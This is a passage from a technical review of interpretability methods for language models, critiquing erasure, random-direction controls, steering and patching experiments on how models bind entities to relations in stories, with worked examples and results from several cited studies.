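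Erasure was also harder in larger models. Jiang adapted two pretrained models with 768 numbers in each hidden state, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and allowed up to 256 deletions. The probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, Pythia still lost 0.71 and Mamba 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces. The models in the CBR study have hidden states more than five times as wide, so a projection of two to five directions could easily miss other copies of the indices.

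The effect of deletion also depends on the layer. For brackets in Pythia-160M, probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by about 30 points. Dai and colleagues chose layer 15 for their main fits because the indices were easiest to read there or nearby, but the model may depend on the indices more at another layer.

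In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between old and new probes in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built a ten-direction subspace from the models' average activations on maths problems in eleven languages, deleted it, and tested how well probes could identify the language. In three of four models, a probe trained before the deletion fell from 100% accuracy to between 24% and 36%. Probes retrained afterwards stayed above 99.7% in every setting tested.

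The information probably survived because the subspace was computed from one collection of problems and the probes were trained on another. Ten directions can hold all the differences between the eleven languages' averages in the first collection, but the averages in the second probably differed in slightly different directions, and a probe with thousands of weights can use small differences. A deletion test for the CBR subspace should therefore refit its probe on the same kind of stories it uses for the questions.

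### Erasing a numerical index

Numerical labels allow a more direct erasure than repeated probing. Let H be the matrix of activations and y the column of relation indices, both with their means subtracted. As in PLS, Hᵀy measures how each number in the activation varies with the index. Take the direction

w = Hᵀy / ‖Hᵀy‖

and delete it from every activation. The covariances become

(I − wwᵀ) Hᵀy = Hᵀy − w‖Hᵀy‖ = 0

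With no covariance left, a linear regression refitted to these activations can do no better than predict the average index. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, w points equally along both coordinates, and deleting it removes both copies. This w is also the first direction PLS finds when it fits one index alone. Erasing both indices takes two such directions.

That removes the numerical trend from 1 to 4 but not every difference between relations. The activations could still separate relations 1 and 4 from relations 2 and 3, for example. Removing all linear differences between the average activations for the twelve index pairs takes up to 11 directions. Punglia and colleagues also used a variant of LEACE, a 2023 method that erases linear information while changing the activations as little as possible.

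Even if the index is completely erased at one layer, later layers can still attend to "Eric" and "lives in" and could rebuild it at "Boston". Researchers would have to delete the subspace at several layers, then refit a probe at a later layer to check that the index hadn't returned.

### What makes a random control fair

Deleting any part of a hidden state can do some damage, so the result needs to be compared with random deletions. The simplest control is to delete the same number of random directions, but this usually removes far less of the activation than deleting the subspace does.

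Take a fixed vector v with d numbers and a random subspace with k dimensions. Only the angle between them matters, so we can keep the subspace fixed and rotate v at random instead. Let the subspace consist of the first k coordinates. No coordinate is special after a random rotation, so each one holds on average 1/d of the squared length of v. The expected squared length inside the subspace is therefore

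(k / d) ‖v‖²

A random subspace with k = 5 dimensions in a space with d = 4,096 should capture about 0.12% of the squared length. Punglia and colleagues measured this share in Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, using the vectors between translations of the same problem. Random subspaces with 10, 20 and 100 dimensions captured 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.76%, against predictions of 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.79%. Their own subspaces captured far more, up to 47.9% with ten dimensions.

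*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its control. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the subspace under study but captured much less of the activation. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the effect was specific to that subspace or would follow from removing any directions the model uses heavily.

One solution is to match the size of the change. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) deletes features, directions that a separate network has extracted from the model. Its control picks other features at random until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the features under study.

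Dai and colleagues' control may also match the size of the disturbance. They multiplied the random directions, R, by the CBR coordinates, so the two disturbances have equal length if both W and R have orthonormal rows. However, they describe R only as randomly generated. If they drew its entries from a standard normal distribution and didn't rescale them, each row would have a length of about 64. The random disturbance would then be about 64 times as long as the CBR one, which would make its lack of effect even more striking.

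Directions of equal length can still differ in importance to the model, because later layers may barely respond to a direction along which activations hardly vary. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%.

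Researchers can match variance in several ways. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, usually within 20%. Deleting them one at a time did almost no damage, so variance alone couldn't explain the effect of the probe's direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws random directions from the eight principal components with the most variance. As another control, it averages the differences between paired examples after randomly reversing some of them. This keeps the data and estimation method the same but is meant to remove the consistent link to the label.

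Using high-variance directions as a control can change the conclusion. Punglia and colleagues deleted ten principal components found without any language labels. This reduced the old probes' accuracy to between 19% and 36% in the same three models, about as much as deleting the language subspace did. Deleting ten random directions had no effect. Comparing only with random directions would therefore have made the language subspace look much more specific than it was.

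A similar control would be useful for the CBR stories. Activations probably vary a lot along the directions that distinguish Boston from Berlin, and disturbing those directions should also lower accuracy, because the model has to name the city. If R was at least as large as W, the published control shows that not every disturbance of that size confuses the model. But disturbing many other high-variance subspaces might still do as much damage as disturbing the CBR subspace.

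One random draw is not enough either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which a cup is one colour in reality and another in a painting. They added a vector to the hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B, which switched its answer to the colour in the painting 48% of the time. Three random vectors of the same length, tested at one layer with the same procedure, switched between 2% and 57% of the answers. Compared with only one of these, the chosen vector could have looked 24 times as effective or less effective. Across 20 random vectors, the rate ranged from 16% to 58% and averaged 40%, so the chosen vector was no better than chance.

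The formula p = (r + 1) / (R + 1) from the shuffled-label controls applies here too, where R is the number of random draws and r is the number that do at least as much damage as the tested subspace. With fewer than 19 draws, p stays above 0.05 even if r is 0. For the CBR subspace, each draw should be a new set of directions. Repeating the test on more stories with the same random matrix only measures how consistent that one draw is.

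### What else the deletion damages

Deleting a subspace could do more damage than deleting any random control subspace simply because the model uses it for everything. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and took the leading principal components of these averages as the subspace.

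Gurnee and colleagues deleted this subspace at one early layer and measured the error in predicting the next token, separately for line breaks and for everything else. The deletion had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. If the model needed the subspace for general language processing, deleting it would have raised the error on ordinary words too. They caution that directions found for one feature may also carry others, but consider this less of a problem for character count because the model uses that subspace almost constantly.

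Their results also show why one probe direction is a poor target for deletion. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variance. Deleting the probe's direction would probably leave enough of the curve for a new probe to recover the count.

Control questions for the CBR subspace should not depend on how the people and things in the story are related. One example is whether the story mentions Berlin. If the subspace is specific to binding, deleting it should lower accuracy on questions about Jose's home but leave accuracy on the control questions almost unchanged.

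A disturbed model's answers can also reveal damage that accuracy alone would miss. In another experiment, Punglia and colleagues weakened the language subspace in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and amplified it in the later ones. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. Dai and colleagues report how often the disturbed models were wrong, but not what they answered instead. If the disturbance affects only the relation index, a model asked for Jose's home should name another of Jose's cities. If it affects only the entity index, the model should name someone else's home. Cities from outside the story, or words that aren't cities, would suggest more general damage.

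## Moving the state and predicting the new answer

Almost any damage will make a model give some wrong answers. Steering is a stricter test, because researchers move an activation in a chosen direction and predict in advance which wrong answer the model will give. Each of the main CBR stories about cities names twelve cities, so a damaged model that picked one of the eleven wrong ones at random would match the prediction only about 9% of the time.

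### Steering the question

Dai and colleagues steered both models on the same one-shot question as before, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", where the right answer is Berlin. They propose that the model reads the relation index from Perm and the entity index from Jose, and combines them at the last token. It then looks for the city in the story with the same index pair, which is [2, 2]. This makes definite predictions:

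| Token they steer | Shift | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Perm" in the question | relation index from 2 to 3 | the city Jose loves |
| "Jose" in the question | entity index from 2 to 3 | the third person's home |
| "to", the last token | either index | the same two cities |

To move an index from j to j + 1, they projected the activations onto the subspace and took the difference between the two averages:

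s = mean of W h for index j + 1 − mean of W h for index j

They then added it to the token's activation:

h* = h + α Wᵀ s

Suppose the subspace has two directions, and the average coordinates are (2, 5) for index 2 and (3, 4) for index 3. Then s, the difference between them, is (1, −1). If the rows of W are orthonormal and α is 1, a token at (2.2, 5.1) moves to (3.2, 4.1). Its deviation from the average for its index stays at (0.2, 0.1). Dai and colleagues used five directions and layers 10 to 20.

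In all five categories and both models, steering any one of the three tokens lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the predicted answer. This result is much more specific than a fall in accuracy.

Still, the reported logits cover only two of the twelve possible answers. Suppose the right city starts with a logit of 20 and the other eleven each have 14. If steering merely disrupted the model's computation, leaving the right city at 16 and the others at 15, the right city's logit would fall and the predicted city's would rise, as in the experiment. Counting how often the predicted city had the highest logit of all twelve could rule this out.

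A random-direction control would help too, but Dai and colleagues report none for steering. Their control for the disturbance experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show how much more likely a random vector would make the predicted answer. That effect can be large. In experiments by Steele and colleagues, random vectors switched up to 58% of answers to the target answer.

This control matters more because Dai and colleagues chose α by beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at each stage, over a range from 0.4 to 1.6. If the indices were evenly spaced and steering were applied at one layer, a strength of 0.4 would move index 2 to 2.4, which is still closest to 2, while a strength of 1.6 would move it to 3.6, which is closest to 4. Steering at several layers could move it further, because activations are running sums and the additions accumulate. A search can find a strength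 that works even when the typical strength doesn't. Random directions should therefore get the same search, and the final scores should come from stories that the search didn't use. The paper doesn't say whether its reported scores come from such stories.

They fitted the projection to the kind of token they were steering, so the subspace they steered at "to" may not be the one at the cities in the story. The proposed lookup doesn't require the two to match, because attention applies one transformation to the token that attends and another to the tokens it attends to. The same index could therefore lie along different directions in the two places. If so, successful steering at the last token isn't direct evidence about the subspace that the earlier probes found in the story. Steering the last token with a vector computed from the story's cities would test whether the two subspaces are the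 same.

### Steering on the altered stories

In the original stories, the third relation is also the third fact about each person. A vector that moved the model from "second fact" to "third fact" would therefore produce the predicted answer without using the relation. The ablated and order-shuffled stories can test whether the vector changes the relation or only the fact's position.

Dai and colleagues repeated the relation steering at the last token on both kinds of altered story. In both models, the original answer's logit again fell and the predicted answer's rose. How much evidence this adds depends on where the steering vector came from.

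In the shuffled story about Eric, the order is Dallas (loved), Boston (home), Portland (birthplace) and Chicago (disliked). Suppose the question asks for his home and the researcher shifts the relation index from 2 to 3.

| What the last token carries | Vector from the original stories | Vector refitted to the shuffled stories |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | Dallas | Dallas |
| The place of the wanted fact among Eric's facts | Portland | Dallas |

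A vector fitted on the original stories would move a place code from the second fact to the third, which is now Portland. Refitting the vector on the shuffled stories would change the predicted answer to Dallas, because the loved city now comes first in every story and the vector would move the place code from the second fact to the first. Only the original vector can distinguish the two codes, and Dai and colleagues don't say which vector they used.

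In the ablated stories, Eric has only a birthplace and a loved city, with indices 1 and 3, so moving either index up by one leads to a relation for which the story gives no city. A shift from 1 to 3 would have a definite answer, as would questions about Ross, who keeps all his facts. The paper doesn't explain how the expected answer was defined for these stories. If a two-step shift computed on the original stories changed the answer about Eric's birthplace to Dallas, that would be good evidence against counting, because the ablated story has no third fact about Eric.

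Steering had the same effect on the tables and template sentences used to make the stories. In the tables, each relation's name appears only in the header, so the model can't rely on a phrase such as "lives in" beside each city. However, the relation index is also the column number, so counting could again explain the effect.

Each relation keeps the same index in all the shuffled stories, so even a clean success on them would not show whether the vector moved an arbitrary index or the relation's meaning.

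### The grid of answers

Dai and colleagues also moved the attributes in the story instead of the tokens in the question. They took 50 stories and drew 10,000 target points, p, from the plane of the first two PLS directions. For each attribute, they shifted its activation according to

h* = h + α Wᵀ(p − W h)

and asked the question to which it was the answer. They recorded its logit at each point, then marked which attribute had the highest logit there. The plane divided into regions in a rough grid, each belonging to one index pair. Logits were highest near the middle of a region and fell smoothly towards its edges. The researchers take this as evidence that the model retrieves attributes from their cells.

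Each logit in the grid comes from a question about the attribute that moved, so the experiment doesn't show that moving Berlin into another city's cell makes it the answer to a question about that city.

A much simpler effect, sensitivity to how far each activation has moved, would be enough to produce the same grid. Suppose moving any city's activation by a distance d lowers that city's logit to 20 − d². At every target point, the city that started nearest then has the highest logit. Since the cities start in a grid, the plane divides into a grid of regions.

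The appendix gives α as −0.4. In the printed formula, a negative value moves the activation away from the target, so a city at 2 with a target of 3 would move to 1.6 instead of 2.4. This may be a sign error. In the example with 20 − d², the grid would look the same either way, because both moves cover the same distance.

A swap would test the cells more directly. The researcher could move Berlin to the average coordinates of the city Jose loves, and move that city to Berlin's. If the model uses the cells, it should now answer a question about Jose's home with the city he loves, and a question about the city he loves with Berlin. Feng and Steinhardt ran this kind of test by exchanging binding tags, but their passages had only one relation.

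Some cells were missing in some categories. For example, Qwen3-8B had no region for the third person's first relation in the stories about personal relationships. Dai and colleagues suggest that they sampled too few points, chose unsuitable settings or used too few dimensions. When they plotted logits along the two index directions, the curves for several attributes overlapped, which supports the explanation that they used too few dimensions.

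A cell can also disappear because the map compares logits from different questions. Suppose neighbouring cells are one unit apart, and one attribute's logit is 17 − d² while its neighbour's is 20 − d², where d is the distance from each attribute's own centre. At the first attribute's centre, its logit is 17 and its neighbour's is 19, so the map doesn't show the first attribute there, even though its position in the subspace may be normal. Subtracting each attribute's starting logit would correct for this.

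### Changing the answer through a dormant direction

Patching, or copying part of a hidden state from one input to another, can produce exactly the predicted answer and still mislead researchers about what the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first changes with the input, but nothing later in the model uses it. The model's answer score equals the second number, which is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Let the original input give (0, 0) and the other input give (4, 0).

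Now take the mixed direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and copy only the part of the state along it. The difference between the two states is (4, 0), so the patch adds

v × (v · (4, 0)) = (2, 2)

| What the researcher copies | State after the patch | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| The disconnected direction | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant direction | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The mixed direction | (2, 2) | 2 |

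The inputs differ along the disconnected direction, and patching along a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions turns part of that difference into movement along the dormant direction. This movement changes the answer through a route that the model doesn't use on either input.

Makelov and colleagues found a realistic case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The prompt ends before the recipient's name, which the model should complete as "Mary". The model does this using information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction carrying that information. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended.

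They searched the hidden units of layer 8's feedforward component, which transforms each token's vector separately, and the running sum after layer 8. The feedforward component has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions among the hidden units have no effect on its output. They scored each patch by how far it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means the average preference is gone, and a higher score means it has reversed.

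| What they patched | Hidden units | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the hidden units, removing the unread part from the patch eliminated most of its effect, and copying the whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. In the running sum, where "unread" means unread by the three attention heads that mainly look up the name, all three patches worked. The researchers also found an effective direction in the hidden units after replacing the component's weights with random ones, so training on the effect of a patch can find a direction even where the component has learned nothing.

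### The reply, and checks that separate the cases

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Real inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and those activations usually vary partly along directions that later components can't read. A genuine representation can therefore include a part that those components can't read.

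Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, and the supposedly illusory direction mixes the first and second. Patching along either direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third number's direction that doesn't affect the output, patching gave only 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. By that test, the direction that carries the signal would also be an illusion.

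The result depends on whether the part that remains is rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, because they patch the subspace it spans. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss entirely.

| Direction | Full patch | Unread part removed, without rescaling | Unread part removed, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third number | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
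| The mixture of the first and second | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions fail the test without rescaling, with the honest direction doing worse, and both pass once rescaling is applied. Because the network has only one output, all directions become the same when the unread part is removed, so the test can't identify the honest direction in this network. It can still be informative in GPT-2, where the component has 768 outputs.

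Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Rotating the axes of the hidden state gives the mixed direction the role of the third number, so calling a direction illusory assumes that the model's components are meaningful units. They defend this assumption by citing evidence that attention heads and feedforward components have different functions.

The two groups agree more about GPT-2. The trained direction in the hidden units made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components share the task, so one that shifts the preference by half could still matter. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 4% in the hidden units and 70% in the running sum. Both groups therefore find strong evidence that the running sum carries the information,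 and little reason to think that this feedforward component normally does.

Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall that trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the answer it was trained to give. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the sentences about names.

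The most useful additional check is to copy the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this as a reference because it requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-number example, the mixed direction contributes 2 and the perpendicular direction contributes −2, for a total of 0.

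Patching a trained direction often changes the model's answer more than patching the whole state. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, patching one direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared training objectives in fourteen models. The standard objective for DAS, which rewards a larger effect, produced directions that had more effect than the whole state at that point in the network on almost all tasks. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect removed most of this excess. The standard objective also produced effects at places earlier in the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

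The CBR steering is less exposed to this problem than DAS, because PLS finds its directions from index labels rather than from changes in the answer, and because the steering acts on the running sum, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking. But the search for α may have reintroduced a preference for large effects. To check, Dai and colleagues could copy the complete last-token activation from a question about Jose's loved city into one about his home. If steering five directions moved the answer further than this copy did, part of the effect would have come from the intervention rather than from information the model normally carries there.

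Copying the whole state can't show which directions carry the information, since in the three-number network it gives the same output as patching either the third number or the mixture. Tracing which earlier components write to a direction helps show whether that direction carries the information. Makelov and colleagues found that the heads known to signal name position write to the direction they identified in the running sum.

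### Why the map must be restricted

Patching experiments often support a claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, a map links the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable should have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. The CBR account could be stated this way, with the entity index and relation index as variables.

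In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that such a match is almost always possible if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume, among other things, that different inputs give different hidden states and that some hidden state can produce each output.

If each question about a story has its own hidden state, a flexible map can assign any index pair to that state, even in a network that has never learned about relations. To test the algorithm, the researcher changes the pair and runs the map backwards to get a new hidden state. An unrestricted map can return a state that happens to produce the required answer, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

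Sutter and colleagues also showed this experimentally, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John with randomly initialised language models. These models can't do the task, but with nonlinear maps the interventions still agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time. The map needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so its complexity can be informative even when the agreement score isn't.

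The CBR projection is linear and has only a few directions, so this result doesn't undermine it directly. But the restriction is an assumption about how models store information, and a linear map could miss part of the relation index if a model stored it along a curve. A flexible enough map would succeed whether the index was there or not, so researchers who try more flexible maps should run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

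### Combining patching, deletion and isolation

Researchers can learn more by applying several interventions to one subspace. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. In their task, the model reads some examples and then a description such as "dried grape", and gives the matching word, "raisin". Most of their results come from Llama-3.1 70B, which has 8,192 numbers in each hidden state.

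They looked for directions shared by the middle and late layers, and used a permutation test to decide how many to keep. They shuffled the concepts separately in each layer, so that "raisin" in one layer might line up with "crepe" in another. After 500 shuffles, they kept the directions whose agreement across layers was stronger than in 95% of the shuffled versions. This left about 1,180 directions.

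They compared interventions on this subspace with the same interventions on random subspaces of equal dimension:

- **Patching.** They spoiled part of the prompt, then restored only the subspace from the intact version. With 24 examples, this recovered up to 91% of the lost performance when the example descriptions were wrong, 88% when the example words were wrong, and 98% when the final description was wrong.
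- **Deletion.** Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts its probability by more than 63%. Performance didn't collapse.
- **Isolation.** Keeping only the subspace and removing everything else preserved nearly normal performance at most layers.

Random subspaces did much worse at patching and isolation, and deleting them did much less damage. Together, the tests show that the subspace contains nearly everything the model needs for this task, but that the model can still partly do the task without it, so some of the information must also exist outside it.

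Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could produce a specific new answer. They took the difference between two concepts in a prompt with one set of examples, used a rotation learned from other concepts to fit it to a prompt with different examples, and added it there. Near layer 44, this raised the log-odds of the predicted word over the original by about 17, far more than with a random subspace. The random control and the new concepts make this a stronger design than the CBR steering, although this score also compares only two words.

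The results were weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as or better than the chosen one. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models rely on more diffuse representations. Their control also becomes much less demanding in small models, because the chosen subspace takes up more of the hidden state.

| Model | Numbers in hidden state | Directions in subspace | Share of a hidden state that a random subspace should capture |
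|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

Patching a random subspace in the 3B model restores about three quarters of the squared difference between the spoiled and intact states, so it should be expected to help. Patching the same share of the hidden state in each model would show how much of the trend comes from this effect.

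The permutation test shows how many directions agree across layers, but it doesn't show how many the model uses. When Xu and colleagues increased the subspace to 2,048 directions in the 70B model, patching restored more performance, although the added directions were less consistent across prompts.

Isolation would probably fail for the CBR subspace even if its two to five directions were enough for the indices, because the model also needs information from outside them to retrieve the word "Berlin". Patching would be a better test. A researcher could corrupt the example in the question, then restore only the CBR coordinates at the last token.

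### A vector that steers may depend on the format

Successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents a relation in every context. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied function vectors, which summarise a task that a model has learned from examples in its prompt and drive its performance on that task. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They grouped by format more than by concept.

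The same models also had more stable representations, which Opiełka and colleagues call concept vectors, from different attention heads. To find the heads for function vectors, they used patching and selected those that affected the answer. For concept vectors, they selected heads whose activations were similar for the same concept across formats. The models represented concepts abstractly, but other representations drove their answers.

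This matters for the CBR steering because Dai and colleagues used only one-shot questions. They avoided direct questions such as "Jose is now living in?" because a model might answer by matching the wording to the story. This precaution is sensible for testing whether the model uses relations, but it leaves open whether the vector would work in another format. If the one-shot vector for moving from home to loved city were perpendicular to the direct-question vector, it would have no component along the direction that matters in direct questions.

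The researchers could compute the vector from one-shot questions and apply it, at the same strength, to direct and multiple-choice questions about the same stories. If it changed the answer from Jose's home to the city he loves in all three formats, the vector would be much less likely to be specific to one format.

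## Experiments that separate order, name and relation

In most of the CBR stories, the next relation is also the next fact, so steering along the relation index can't separate the two. Other researchers have written texts in which order, names and relations point to different answers. Many of these researchers read the model's state at the end of the question instead of at the attributes in the story, so their results are mostly evidence about how a model looks up a fact rather than how it stores one.

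### Place in the list or name in the question

Zhou gave models short lists of facts, for example that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt after a question about Alice, did the same for a question about Bob, and subtracted one from the other. The average of this difference over many lists with different names is the ordinal vector:

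v(1→2) = mean of [h(question about fact 2) − h(question about fact 1)]

The hypothesis behind it is that

h = c + a(p) + a small error

where c depends only on the list, and a(p) depends only on p, the place in the list of the fact that answers the question. The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, from Alibaba, Google and Meta.

Reversing the order of the two facts tests whether the state encodes the name in the question or the place of the matching fact in the list. If the state encoded the name, switching the question from Alice to Bob would move it in the same direction in both orders, and the cosine between the two changes would be 1. If it encoded the fact's place, the change would reverse direction and the cosine would be −1. The measured cosines were −0.93 in Qwen, −0.82 in Gemma and −0.85 in Llama.

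Averaging over lists could hide a part of the state that depends on particular names. But the changes for individual pairs of new names had average cosines of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 with the ordinal vector. Squaring these cosines shows that, on average, at most about 14%, 23% and 15% of a change's squared length lay in other directions, so the particular names could account for only a small part of it.

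The reversal test can detect a name code. It gave a cosine of +0.98 in a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B trained on only 5 billion tokens, and −0.61 by 42 billion tokens. The name also matters early in the computation of a fully trained model. Across lists that shared the same names and foods, the name in the question explained at least 93% of the variation between questions after the first layer. At the layers used for the main tests, adding the name as a predictor alongside the fact's place explained at most 10 percentage points more.

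When each fact has one subject, the second fact is also the fact about the second person. To separate fact order from name order, Zhou gave one fact two subjects: Alice and Bob eat the apple, Carol the pear, Dave the plum and Emma the fig. Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. When the two places differed, the state was closer to the average state for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. Ordinal vectors chosen by fact order produced their predicted answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama, while those chosen by name order never produced theirs.

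Dai and colleagues propose a lookup in which the last token carries the entity index. Carol is the third person to appear, so her entity index is 3, but the state after a question about her matched fact 2, which conflicts with this lookup. The printed CBR stories never give one fact to two people, so they don't separate the count of people from the count of facts.

### Steering new lists

If a list has only two facts, any disturbance that makes the model name the other food produces the other fact's answer. Zhou therefore tested steering on lists of four facts, with names and foods that were not in the lists used to compute the vectors. If a list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding v(1→2) after a question about Petra should produce "amaranth".

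Qwen gave the predicted answer 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Random directions of the same length produced it in at most 0.01% of cases. Replacing the state with the one that follows a real question about Freya set a practical upper limit of 96.9% for Qwen, 96.4% for Gemma and 91.9% for Llama. This test is stricter than the logit comparisons in the CBR steering because it scores complete answers and the model could answer with any of the four foods.

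In a separate test, Zhou compared the ordinal vector with vectors from inputs that lacked the facts. This test scaled all the vectors to the same length and used different lists than the main test did, so the rates in the table aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Input used to compute the vector | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of facts | 71.3% | 41.7% | 10.3% |
| The question alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
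| The names, in the order of their facts | 2.5% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| The names, shuffled | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A list of names has a first and a second name but no facts to look up. The poor results with such a list suggest that the vector comes from matching the question to the facts, not from a general concept of "second".

Token distance is another possible explanation, because the second fact in a uniform list always ends the same number of tokens before the question. Zhou added filler of different lengths and examined cases where order and distance pointed to different facts. Answers matched the order more often than the original distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

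The vector from the plain lists also worked on short paragraphs, which are closer to the CBR stories. When four facts appeared with varied verbs among unrelated sentences, it produced the predicted answer in 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0% of cases. With lists of eight facts, the rates fell to 33.7%, 21.1% and 7.2%, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. The average states for later facts lay closer together, which makes them easier to confuse. The main CBR stories have twelve facts, so a code that relied only on place in the list would probably represent many of them close together.

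### Why a shared relation cancels

Zhou repeated the experiment with six relations: eating a dish, owning an animal, visiting a city, having a job, playing an instrument and playing a sport. After rescaling, the vector from "eats" came within five percentage points of each relation's own vector in every model. However, the method can't show that the state after the question contains nothing about the relation.

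Suppose the state also has a part g(r) that depends on the relation in the question:

h = c + a(p) + g(r)

Both questions about a list use the same relation, so subtracting them gives

[c + a(2) + g(r)] − [c + a(1) + g(r)] = a(2) − a(1)

The relation disappears from the difference between states, however large g(r) is. For example, suppose the first number in a state gives the fact's place and the second encodes the relation. Moving from fact 1 to fact 2 changes the state from (1, 10) to (2, 10) for "eats" and from (1, 50) to (2, 50) for "owns". The difference is (1, 0) both times, although the "eats" states are far from the "owns" states.

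Reuse across relations therefore shows that the models mark a fact's place in much the same way for all six. To test what they do with the relation, an experiment has to use a different relation in each of the two questions.

### Changing the person or the relation

Zhou's appendices include such an experiment. Each list has two people and two relations, such as eating and carrying, in a small version of the CBR grid. In the lists used to compute the vectors, Alice eats the apple and carries the pear, and then Bob eats the plum and carries the peach. One vector changes the person, from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, and another changes the relation, from what Alice eats to what she carries.

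The test lists contain the same kinds of fact in another order. In one, Alice eats the apple, Bob carries the peach, Alice carries the pear, and Bob eats the plum. Alice is still the first person to appear and eating is still the first relation, so every food keeps its CBR index pair and only the places in the list change. After a question about what Alice eats, the vectors from the original order should therefore give different answers under the two accounts.

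| Vector from the original order | If the state carries the two indices | If the state carries the fact's place |
|---|---|---|
| From what Alice eats to what Bob eats (fact 1 to fact 3) | plum | pear |
| From what Alice eats to what Alice carries (fact 1 to fact 2) | pear | peach |

Zhou scored how often each vector produced the answer to the new question (the middle column). The second row of results below uses vectors chosen to match the facts' new places.

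| Vector | Person changes: Qwen, Gemma, Llama | Relation changes: Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| For the same pair of questions in the original order | 9.0%, 17.6%, 6.2% | 22.6%, 5.5%, 0.7% |
| For the facts' new places | 69.7%, 40.8%, 15.7% | 61.6%, 19.9%, 0.6% |
| The real state for the new question | 90.2%, 79.2%, 29.8% | 77.3%, 73.6%, 11.8% |

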